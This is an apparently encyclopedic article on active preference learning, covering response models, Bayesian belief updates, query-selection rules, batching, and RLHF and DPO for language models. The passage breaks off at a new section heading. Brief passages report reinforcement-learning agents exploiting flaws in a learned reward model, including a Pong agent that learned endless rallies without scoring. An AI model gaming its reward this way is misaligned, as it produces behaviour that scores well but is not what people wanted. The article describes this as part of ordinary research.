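# Active preference learning from human queries and the user's model of the learner

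## How pairwise comparisons teach a system what a person wants

Active preference learning is a method in robotics and machine learning for finding out what a person wants from an automated system. The system, called the *learner*, shows the person, called the *user*, two ways of doing a task and asks which is better. (Many papers call the user a teacher, an annotator or a labeler.) Each such question is a *query*, and the learner uses the answers so far to choose the next one. Users also form an idea of what the learner already knows and what it will do with their answers. That idea can be wrong, and the standard mathematics does not account for it.

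### Why ask for comparisons at all

A system that plans its own behaviour needs a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the user wants it. This rule can be hard for an engineer to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express that goal in terms of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

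Alternatively, the user can demonstrate the task, and the learner can infer a reward function that would explain the demonstration. For this, the user must be able to perform the task. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of a many-jointed robot arm or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and struggle just as much to give a motion a numerical score. Even a competent demonstration can misrepresent what the user wants. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, cite driving research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves.

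Comparing two options is easier for the user than scoring each one, and there is some direct evidence for this. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers in each. Some workers gave numerical answers, and others only said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into comparisons so that they could compare the two groups' errors. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those converted from estimates, and the median worker finished in 84 seconds instead of 305. The gap in errors was much smaller in the two tasks closest to a question of taste. Direct comparisons had an error rate of 29%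 against 31% for rating advertising taglines, and 22% against 27% for rating the relevance of search results. Those two tasks had no right answer, so their error rates measure how often workers disagreed with one another.

The evidence for queries over demonstrations is more mixed. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, had 15 people train a physical robot arm once with five keyboard demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 queries. Participants thought the second method produced the better robot and preferred using it, but they did not rate it as easier. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the system to generate each query. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had one group of 12 people answer queries and another group of 12 give demonstrations by moving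 the arm by hand, and measured workload with a standard questionnaire. Physical demand was far lower for queries (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with groups this small the difference could be chance, and most of it disappeared when the researchers excluded physical demand. The case for queries over demonstrations therefore seems to rest mainly on the difficulty of controlling a robot, and much less on any proven saving of mental effort.

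An answer that picks one of two options carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration can reveal much more. Learners therefore choose their queries by a formula, called the *selection rule*, instead of showing pairs at random.

### From behaviour to a score, and from scores to an answer

The standard method needs a way to describe behaviour in numbers. A *trajectory* is a complete course of behaviour, formally the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. *Features* are measurements of a trajectory that might matter to the user. In the driving simulator that Bıyık and colleagues used, they were the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading and the smallest distance to another vehicle. The usual assumption is that the reward is *linear* in the features: multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. For a trajectory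 $\xi$ with features $\Phi_1(\xi), \dots, \Phi_k(\xi)$,

$$R(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi).$$

The designer supplies the features, so the learner only has to find the weights $w$. This keeps the problem small enough to solve with few queries, but it is a strong assumption. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets, which different users value differently. The speed and angle of the shot fully describe what the robot does, but a weighted sum of the two cannot express every possible ranking of the targets. A linear reward would need extra features, such as the distance to each target. Bıyık and colleagues use a more flexible reward function instead.

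The learner also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how the user's answer depends on the user's reward function. A perfectly consistent user would always pick the option with the higher reward. Real people slip, particularly when the options are close, so the usual model makes the answer a matter of probability:

$$P(\text{answer } A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

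This is the logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If the two rewards are equal, the user picks either option with probability one half. If one reward is higher by one point, the user picks that option with probability 0.73. The probability rises to 0.88 for a difference of two points and 0.98 for four. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

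The formula uses only the difference between the rewards. Adding ten points to every trajectory would change no answer, so comparisons can never show how good an option is in absolute terms. The size of the weights does matter, because it determines how consistent the user is. If every weight were doubled, the user would choose the lower-reward option less often. Some versions represent this consistency explicitly with a separate multiplier, the rationality coefficient. When it is zero, both answers are equally likely, and when it is large, the user is almost certain to choose the option with the higher reward.

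Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues use the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the similar cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Some systems let the user say the options are about equal. Christiano and colleagues counted such an answer as half a vote for each option and threw out pairs the user could not compare.

### One answer, worked through

An invented example shows how an answer changes the learner's estimate of what the user wants. A robot has to put away the dishes, and two features matter: whether it stacks them, and whether it carries them low, where a fall would do less damage. Each feature is 1 if the robot does it and 0 otherwise. The robot shows the user two trajectories. In option A, it stacks the dishes but carries them high. In option B, it carries them low but does not stack them.

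The learner considers two hypotheses about the user. Under hypothesis 1 stacking has weight 3 and low carrying has weight 1. Hypothesis 2 reverses the weights. The response model turns each hypothesis into a prediction:

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (stacking 3, low carrying 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Hypothesis 2 (stacking 1, low carrying 3) | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |

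The *learner's belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible reward functions. Here it starts at 50% for each hypothesis. After an answer the learner applies Bayes' theorem: it multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the answer, then rescales so that the results add up to one. In symbols, where $b_i(w)$ is the belief in weights $w$ before query $Q_i$, and $q_i$ is the answer,

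$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto P(q_i \mid Q_i, w)\, b_i(w).$$

Suppose the user answers A. For hypothesis 1 the product is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, and for hypothesis 2 it is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. The total is 0.50, so the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.44 / 0.50, or 88%. If the robot shows the same pair again and the user gives the same answer, it rises to 98%. Each answer A multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by about 7.4, and each answer B divides them by the same amount, so an A followed by a B returns the probability to 50%.

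The update tolerates occasional slips. A user with the weights of hypothesis 2 will still answer A about 12% of the time, which makes the learner lean the wrong way, but two such slips in a row happen only about 1.4% of the time. The logistic model assumes that slips are very rare when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought human raters make mistakes at some constant rate even then, so they built in a 10% chance that the user answers at random. With that correction, the dish learner becomes confident a little more slowly, reaching 84% after one answer of A and 97% after two.

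What the learner learns depends on the choice of pair as well as the answer. If the robot had shown one trajectory that both stacks the dishes and carries them low, and another that does neither, the user would have had a 98% chance of picking the first under both hypotheses. The user would have found the query very easy, but the learner's probability for each hypothesis would have stayed at 50%.

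A real learner faces a continuous range of weights over several features, not two hypotheses. It usually approximates its belief with a large sample of possible weight vectors and applies the same rule of multiplying and rescaling.

### From robots to language models

Learning behaviour from comparisons predates its current popularity. Christiano and colleagues trace their basic approach to 2012 work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, which dealt with small problems and hand-coded features. In robotics, Sadigh and colleagues applied the method to continuous motion among other moving agents, such as a car in traffic, using a learner that constructs its own pairs of trajectories. In their driving simulations, it reached the desired reward function faster than learners that did not choose their queries. They then tried it in a study with people.

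In the same year, Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They dropped the hand-written features and trained a second neural network, the *reward model*, to score behaviour directly. Three processes ran side by side. The acting network practised maximising the score from the current reward model. The system cut pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from that practice and sent them to a person to compare. It also adjusted the reward model so that the logistic formula gave high probability to the answers collected so far.

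Contractors answered most of the queries, taking three to five seconds on each. With 700 answers, the system performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 queries in under an hour, although nobody had written a reward function for a backflip. The system needed new comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

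The same recipe, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), now shapes large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and first train it to imitate good answers written by people. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. One pair in their survey responds to a question about who is president of South Africa. One model had named Jacob Zuma, the other Cyril Ramaphosa with a reminder to check recent sources, and the annotator preferred the second. A reward model learns from many such pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for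 straying far from where it started, since a model that strays may find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

This has the same structure as the dish example. The features are the language model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer, a list of 4,096 numbers in one widely used model with seven billion parameters, and the simplest reward model is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues note that fitting it to comparisons is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The standard pipeline differs from the dish learner in two ways: it keeps a single best-fitting reward model instead of a belief over several, and it pools the judgments of many annotators, who may want different things, as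 if they came from one user.

In all these versions the learner multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, which is valid only if each answer depends solely on the two options shown and the user's reward function. Bıyık and colleagues state this assumption. Merker and colleagues relax it in one respect, since their robot tells users which features to attend to and then treats the answer as a judgement on those features alone. People may well consider more than that when they answer. One participant in the robot-arm study by Bıyık and colleagues found it tricky to infer what the queries were asking, which suggests that the participant was doing more than comparing two motions. The formula has no term for the purpose a user reads into a query, or for what the user thinks the robot has already learned. If someone who cares most about low carrying answers A because they assume the robot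 already knows this, the learner still assigns hypothesis 1 a probability of 88%.

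## How the learner chooses its next question

An active learner starts with a belief about what the user wants, which may treat every set of weights as equally likely. It scores many candidate queries against that belief, shows the user the highest-scoring one, and updates the belief when the user answers. It then rescores the queries and repeats the process, because a question that would have been informative at the start may be pointless once the user has answered a similar one.

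Ideally, the learner would plan the whole series of questions in advance, with a different follow-up for each possible answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) note in *Asking Easy Questions* that finding the best series is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. Practical learners are therefore *greedy*, meaning they choose the query that looks best for the next step and ignore later steps. They differ mainly in their selection rule.

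### How much one answer can tell the learner

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, counted in bits. A learner with $N$ equally likely reward functions has $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty, so halving the number of possibilities removes one bit. Suppose that the user never slips, so that each reward function allows only one answer to a given query, and that a fraction $m$ of the reward functions predict answer A. If the user answers A, $mN$ possibilities remain and the uncertainty falls by $\log_2(1/m)$ bits. If the user answers B, it falls by $\log_2(1/(1-m))$ bits. The learner expects A with probability $m$ and B with probability $1-m$, so the average reduction is

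$$H(m) = m \log_2 \frac{1}{m} + (1-m) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

This quantity is the *binary entropy* of $m$, and the result also holds when some reward functions are more likely than others. It peaks at one bit when $m$ is one half, and falls to 0.72 bits when $m$ is 0.8 and 0.14 bits when $m$ is 0.98. In the last case, an answer of B would remove 5.6 bits of uncertainty, but the learner gives that answer a probability of only 0.02.

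Each answer to a pairwise query gives at most one bit, so a learner needs about ten answers to single out one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, even if the user makes no mistakes and every query splits the remaining possibilities in half. Real users make mistakes, which lowers the value of each answer below $H(m)$. The maximum depends on the number of possible answers. A choice among four trajectories can yield up to two bits, and adding an "about equal" button raises the limit for a pair to about 1.58 bits.

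### Volume removal

This derivation suggests a simple strategy: look for a pair where the learner thinks each answer has a probability of one half. *Volume removal*, the rule in the early robotics work by Sadigh and colleagues, amounts to this. Before the learner rescales the products in its Bayesian update, they add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the "volume" that the answer has removed. In the dish example the products after an answer of A added up to 0.50, so the answer removed half the volume. The rule picks the query with the largest average shortfall:

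$$V(Q) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid Q)\,\bigl(1 - P(q \mid Q)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_{q} P(q \mid Q)^2.$$

Here $P(q \mid Q)$ is the probability of answer $q$ to query $Q$, averaged over the learner's belief. For a pair of trajectories, the score is $2m(1-m)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when $m = 0.5$.

The dish robot's query, which compares stacking (option A) with low carrying (option B), gets the maximum score of 0.5, but so does a query that shows the user the same trajectory twice. When the trajectories are identical, both hypotheses give each answer a probability of one half, so the answer provides no information. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved that a query with identical options is always among the best possible under volume removal. They think the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best query tended to get stuck on other, more informative ones.

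A designer could easily filter out identical pairs, but nearly identical ones are also a problem. In an example from the same paper, a robot is learning how fast it should reach for a plate, and assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. To cut the range in half, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would give the robot a full bit of information, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds.

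### Expected information gain

A learner can be unsure of the answer because its hypotheses about the user disagree, or because the user could go either way. Volume removal does not distinguish between the two. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues replaced it with *expected information gain*, the average reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. One way to write it is

$$I(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H(q \mid Q, w)\bigr].$$

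The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights $w$, and it comes entirely from the user's inconsistency. If the user always answers consistently, the second term is zero and the score is the binary entropy $H(m)$.

In the dish example, the learner gives each answer a probability of one half, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis, the user picks the better option with probability 0.88, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. The table compares this query with three others. In the nearly identical pair, option A stacks a tenth more of the dishes and option B carries them a tenth lower.

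| Query | Learner's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Part due to the user's inconsistency (bits) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking against low carrying | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The same trajectory twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A nearly identical pair | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Both good features against neither | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |

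Volume removal gives the first three queries the same score, although only one of them is worth asking. Information gain gives them different scores without adding a bonus for easy questions. A pair scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the user can give it with confidence. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

This preference for easy questions depends on the response model. If the model represented the user as perfectly consistent, the second term would be zero for any two trajectories with different rewards, and the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would again provide a full bit of information.

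### Evidence that the questions are easier

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly generated reward functions. Information gain found the right weights faster in all four. Simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run with information gain, and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Adding an "about equal" option reduced these averages to between 1.1 and 1.7 for information gain and between 2.0 and 2.8 for volume removal. The simulated users made errors in the way the response model predicts, so the results mostly confirm that information gain works when its assumptions are true.

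The researchers then recruited 15 people for a driving simulator and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 for a physical robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. They rated the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced more pairs that they could not tell apart, though this difference was significant only in the two simulations.

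At the end of the simulated tasks, participants compared two trajectories, one based on the weights from each rule. They preferred the information-gain trajectory in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison for the physical arm because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long. They had also asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so ordinary users may be less consistent. Still, the results are good evidence that information gain produces questions that are easier for people, and reasonable evidence that the learner also learns more from them.

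### When to stop asking

Information gain is measured in bits, so a designer can also set a penalty in bits for the user's time or effort. The learner subtracts this penalty from each query's information gain and stops when no query has a positive result. In the dish example, the first query has an information gain of 0.47 bits. The gain from repeating it falls to 0.21 bits after an answer of A, and to 0.04 after a second A. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the learner would stop after the second A, 98% sure of hypothesis 1.

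Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, but it relies on questions losing value as answers come in. That holds on average for a fixed list of questions, but not after every answer. If the third answer in the dish example were B, the probability of hypothesis 1 would drop back to 88% and the same query would again be worth 0.21 bits. If each query cost 0.05 bits, the rule would stop after two answers of A. A learner that asked a third time, and a fourth time only after an answer of B, would gain 0.067 bits on average at an average cost of 0.057 bits. The rule is still a sensible approximation, but it can stop slightly too early.

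The case for choosing queries greedily, one at a time, is empirical. The 2019 paper claimed a mathematical guarantee that greedy queries would come close to the best possible series. In their later work on combining demonstrations with queries, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues wrote that information gain has no such guarantee, because its returns do not always diminish when each question depends on earlier answers. They also pointed out that the existing guarantee for volume removal is little indication of how well the learner learns.

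### Faster questions and better candidates

Users have to wait while the learner searches for a query. In simulations reported in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), a learner that constructed each pair from scratch took an average of 36 seconds per query in a driving task and 146 seconds for a swimming robot. One solution is to choose a *batch* of queries, perhaps ten at a time, and update the belief only after the user has answered them all. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) presented an early version of this method. The 2024 versions took about three seconds per query, but part of the speedup came from choosing from a ready-made list of 500,000 pairs, whereas the slower learner searched the full range of possible motions. Batches also allow several people with similar preferences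 to answer at the same time.

The drawback is that no query in the batch can take account of the answers to the others. The ten queries with the highest scores may be near copies of one another, in which case the last nine add little. Checking every combination is impractical, because there are more than $10^{16}$ ways to choose ten queries from 200. A simple shortcut, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and discards the less informative one until ten remain. A more principled method uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two queries with information gains $g_1$ and $g_2$ and a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, it gives the pair a score proportional to

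$$g_1^2\, g_2^2\, (1 - s^2).$$

The score for a pair of queries is high when both are informative and zero when they are identical. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh tested the methods on five tasks with 100 simulated users each. The determinantal method did best in four tasks and successive elimination in the fifth, while choosing the ten highest-scoring queries came last overall. Larger batches reduced computing time but required more answers.

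In a study in the same paper, ten people each answered 150 queries in each of two tasks. The learned weights reflected recognisable differences between participants, such as which basket they wanted the robot to aim for. The researchers judged that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. The study used only one selection method, so it shows that choosing queries in batches can work with people, but not how this compares with other ways of choosing them.

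The learner can only choose from the candidate pairs it has, so the choice of candidates also matters. Random motions may be adequate for a short task, but they are a poor source of informative pairs for a task like a long delivery route. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) generate candidates by drawing several possible reward functions from the learner's belief and working out what the robot should do if each were the true one. Their system also designs new environments in which the resulting trajectories would differ. The method improved learning in a simple grid world and on real street maps. A follow-up, *CRED* (2026), uses information gain to choose among the candidates and describes generating good pairs as a major challenge for the field.

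Neural networks pose another computational problem, because information gain requires a sample of plausible reward functions and a network has too many parameters for the usual sampling methods. A common alternative is to train several networks separately and choose the query on which they disagree most about the winner. Like volume removal, this method accounts for which option each network prefers but not how strongly, so the nearly identical dish trajectories could divide the networks as completely as the useful query does. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes information gain as the state of the art for simpler reward functions and extends it to neural networks. Its method tracks uncertainty only along a few directions in which the network's parameters can vary. On simulated control tasks, it needed no more answers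 than four standard alternatives and ran much faster.

### Questions that would change the robot's behaviour

Information gain counts every bit about the weights equally, even if the answer would not affect what the robot does. Suppose the dish robot can stack the dishes and also carry them low. That trajectory is the best choice under both hypotheses, with a reward of 4 in each case, so asking the user to compare stacking with low carrying would not change the robot's behaviour. The query would still have an information gain of 0.47 bits.

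Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, discuss a rule that Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith proposed in 2020 to deal with this. It relies on *regret*, the reward that the user loses if the robot acts on the wrong weights. For two possible sets of weights $w^a$ and $w^b$, with best trajectories $\xi^a$ and $\xi^b$, the score is

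$$P(w^a)\,P(w^b)\,\bigl[R_a(\xi^a) - R_a(\xi^b) + R_b(\xi^b) - R_b(\xi^a)\bigr].$$

The learner finds the pair of weight sets with the highest score and shows the user the best trajectory for each set. For the robot that can do both things at once, the best trajectories are the same and the score is zero, so the learner has no reason to ask. If a stack were too tall to carry low, the best trajectories would be options A and B, and the score would be 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1. However, the learner has to find the best trajectory for any reward function, which can be slow or impossible in complicated tasks.

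Ellis and colleagues propose a more general rule that avoids this requirement. The designer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand, for example whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The learner then chooses the query that maximises

$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\bigl[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(w, w')\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[P(q \mid Q, w)\bigr]}.$$

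The learner looks for the query after which two reward functions drawn from its updated belief would, on average, be most similar, as measured by $f$. Information gain is the special case where $f$ is the logarithm of the updated probability of the weights. The designer can calculate $f$ on trajectories from the setting where the robot will work, even if the queries come from a different one.

The researchers tested this kind of transfer in three settings. In one, the queries showed one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the learned reward had to work for a different arm. In another, they learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied the result to a philosophy forum. The third was an artificial task with 15 features. Versions of the new rule beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because the researchers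 scored the methods with the same similarity measures it optimises. All the answers were simulated, so the tests don't establish whether people find these questions as easy as the ones that information gain selects.

### Starting from demonstrations

A learner can also save queries by starting with a better belief about the reward function. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues first ask the user for demonstrations and raise the probability of reward functions that would score those demonstrations highly, and then the learner starts its queries. They prove that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration contributes the same amount of information whenever it comes, but the learner can choose better queries if it has already seen the demonstration.

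In their simulations, one demonstration followed by ten queries did as well as 30 queries alone in the driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. With the arm, the learner improved more slowly after three demonstrations than after one, though still faster than after none. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations with the arm, since several poor ones can lead the learner to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

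Merker and colleagues (2026) address this problem. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee might steer it carefully around a laptop but give little attention to its distance from people. A learner that assumes these demonstrations fully reflect the person's preferences has to use its first few queries to correct the resulting mistakes. Their method sorts features into three groups: those the user taught well, those that matter but the user neglected (which the paper calls *underspecified*), and those irrelevant to the task. It detects neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to help identify irrelevant ones.

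The learner then edits its starting belief. It keeps what it inferred about the features the user taught well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It still chooses questions by ordinary information gain, but because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, it now selects pairs that differ in those features.

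Across 20 simulated configurations, the edited belief improved the reward over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%. But if the method misclassifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it can discard useful information that the learner then has to recover through queries.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people. Each participant answered queries under four conditions, with either the standard or the edited belief, and with or without an explanation that named the neglected feature. The edited belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward after ten queries (p < 0.001 for both), and they helped more together. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced workload, but participants' rankings showed no significant preference among the conditions. The test was close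 to a best case for the method because the learner had the correct grouping of features in every condition, and participants worked towards four objectives set by the researchers instead of their own preferences.

In simulation, learning sometimes levelled off or got worse as queries with explanations accumulated, because the answers didn't show how to balance the neglected feature against the rest. Some participants disliked having to consider only one feature, and one said they "liked balancing" the features themselves. If a user does this despite the instruction, the learner will attribute the whole answer to the feature it asked about.

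### When the response model is wrong

Each of these selection rules scores queries by the learner's belief, which depends on how the learner has used its response model to interpret earlier answers. Most of the rules also use the response model to predict the next answer. An error in the model therefore affects both which questions the learner asks and what it concludes from the answers.

In the earlier example, the user cares most about low carrying but answers A because they assume the robot already knows this. After two such answers, the learner values the same query at only 0.04 bits, although this is the question most likely to reveal the mistake. If it asked only questions worth more than 0.1 bits, it would stop asking altogether.

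Bıyık, Palan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the user, and suggest adapting the model to each person. They show how a learner could estimate the smallest difference a user can perceive and how random the user's answers are. Neither estimate would show what the user thinks the learner already knows.

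## Whether choosing questions helps when training language models

Fine-tuning a language model can take tens of thousands of comparisons, and in fields such as medicine each one may need an expert's judgement. Active learning could therefore save a lot of human effort, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 have given conflicting results on whether carefully chosen comparisons work better than random ones.

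### What changes when the options are texts

When training a language model, a query consists of a prompt and two answers. A robot can search a continuous range of motions for an informative pair, but a language-model learner usually picks from answers that a model has already written. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated answers to each prompt with 30 open models from 12 families. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, drew all the answers from the model they were training. A developer can also try to make the model write more informative answers. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with a bonus for exploring regions where past comparisons leave the reward uncertain.

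Uncertainty is harder to calculate for a large network. Melikidze and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of small networks that share a large, fixed one. For each answer, the average of their scores is the estimated reward $r$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty. The learner can then use $r + c\sigma$ as an optimistic estimate and $r - c\sigma$ as a pessimistic one, where the designer sets $c$. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also keep the language model fixed, but learn only a weighted sum of its internal features. This lets them use statistical theory to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in reward between two answers.

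Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, relies on an *implicit reward* for answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Fitting the logistic response model to these rewards makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. *Online* DPO collects new comparisons of the model's own answers during training. DPO uses each comparison both as evidence of what people want and as a training example.

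Labels usually arrive in batches. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 in their main experiments. A developer with many annotators can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a separate rationality coefficient and select the query and the annotator together. Many of these methods assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every topic.

### Close calls or clear winners

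One family of selection rules comes from *optimal experimental design*, the statistical theory of which measurements to take. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison provides about the weights as

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top},$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two answers' features and $p$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer. This expression is a matrix, and it describes how much the comparison reveals about each combination of weights. A *D-optimal* rule adds up the matrices for a set of comparisons and maximises the determinant of the sum, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty. A *G-optimal* rule reduces the largest remaining uncertainty about any single comparison. The factor $p(1-p)$ favours close calls: it is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.11 when $p$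 is 0.88 and 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98.

Zhao and Jun argue that these criteria still waste labels. If the learner only needs to know which answer in each pair people prefer, it can ignore any pair whose confidence interval lies entirely on one side of zero, however wide the interval is. Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^{\top} z|,$$

where $z$ is the difference in features, $\hat\theta$ the estimated weights and $D(z)$ half the width of the interval. The score is the distance by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. Two nearly identical answers score close to zero, because their interval is very narrow, so the rule avoids the trap that volume removal falls into.

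The saving in labels can be large in theory. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each depending on its own weight. The reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small $\epsilon$. A G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

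Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with an *instance-dependent* guarantee, meaning that the number of labels it needs depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is. The main term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\; \frac{\text{uncertainty about } z \text{ under allocation } \lambda}{(\text{true reward difference for } z)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives. They prove that no method which works reliably on all such problems can do much better than this term, provided the true reward differences are not too large. The gap is at most a factor of about 1.2 if no difference exceeds two points, and about 7 if the limit is four, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

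The guarantee applies to an idealised annotator whose answers follow the logistic model exactly and are independent each time a pair comes up. At the end, the algorithm repeats all its questions, because the statistical bound does not cover questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

Other rules instead select pairs in which one answer is likely to be clearly better. DeltaUCB, from Melikidze and colleagues, chooses the pair with the largest gap between an optimistic estimate of one answer's quality and a pessimistic estimate of the other's. Their double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two random reward functions that fit the labels so far, then pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other. Both build on the "delta learning hypothesis" that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either is.

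Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply a related idea to choosing prompts. They generate five answers to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict $p$ for every pair, and average $(p - \tfrac12)^2$ to get the prompt's *preference variance*. They prove that a prompt with very low preference variance can produce only a small update in DPO. Because this is an upper limit, high variance allows a large update but does not guarantee a useful one.

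These two approaches conflict. Since $p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - (p-\tfrac12)^2$, a prompt's preference variance rises by exactly as much as the average value of $p(1-p)$ falls. If the feature differences were equal, optimal design would rank the prompts with the highest preference variance lowest.

### The conflicting results

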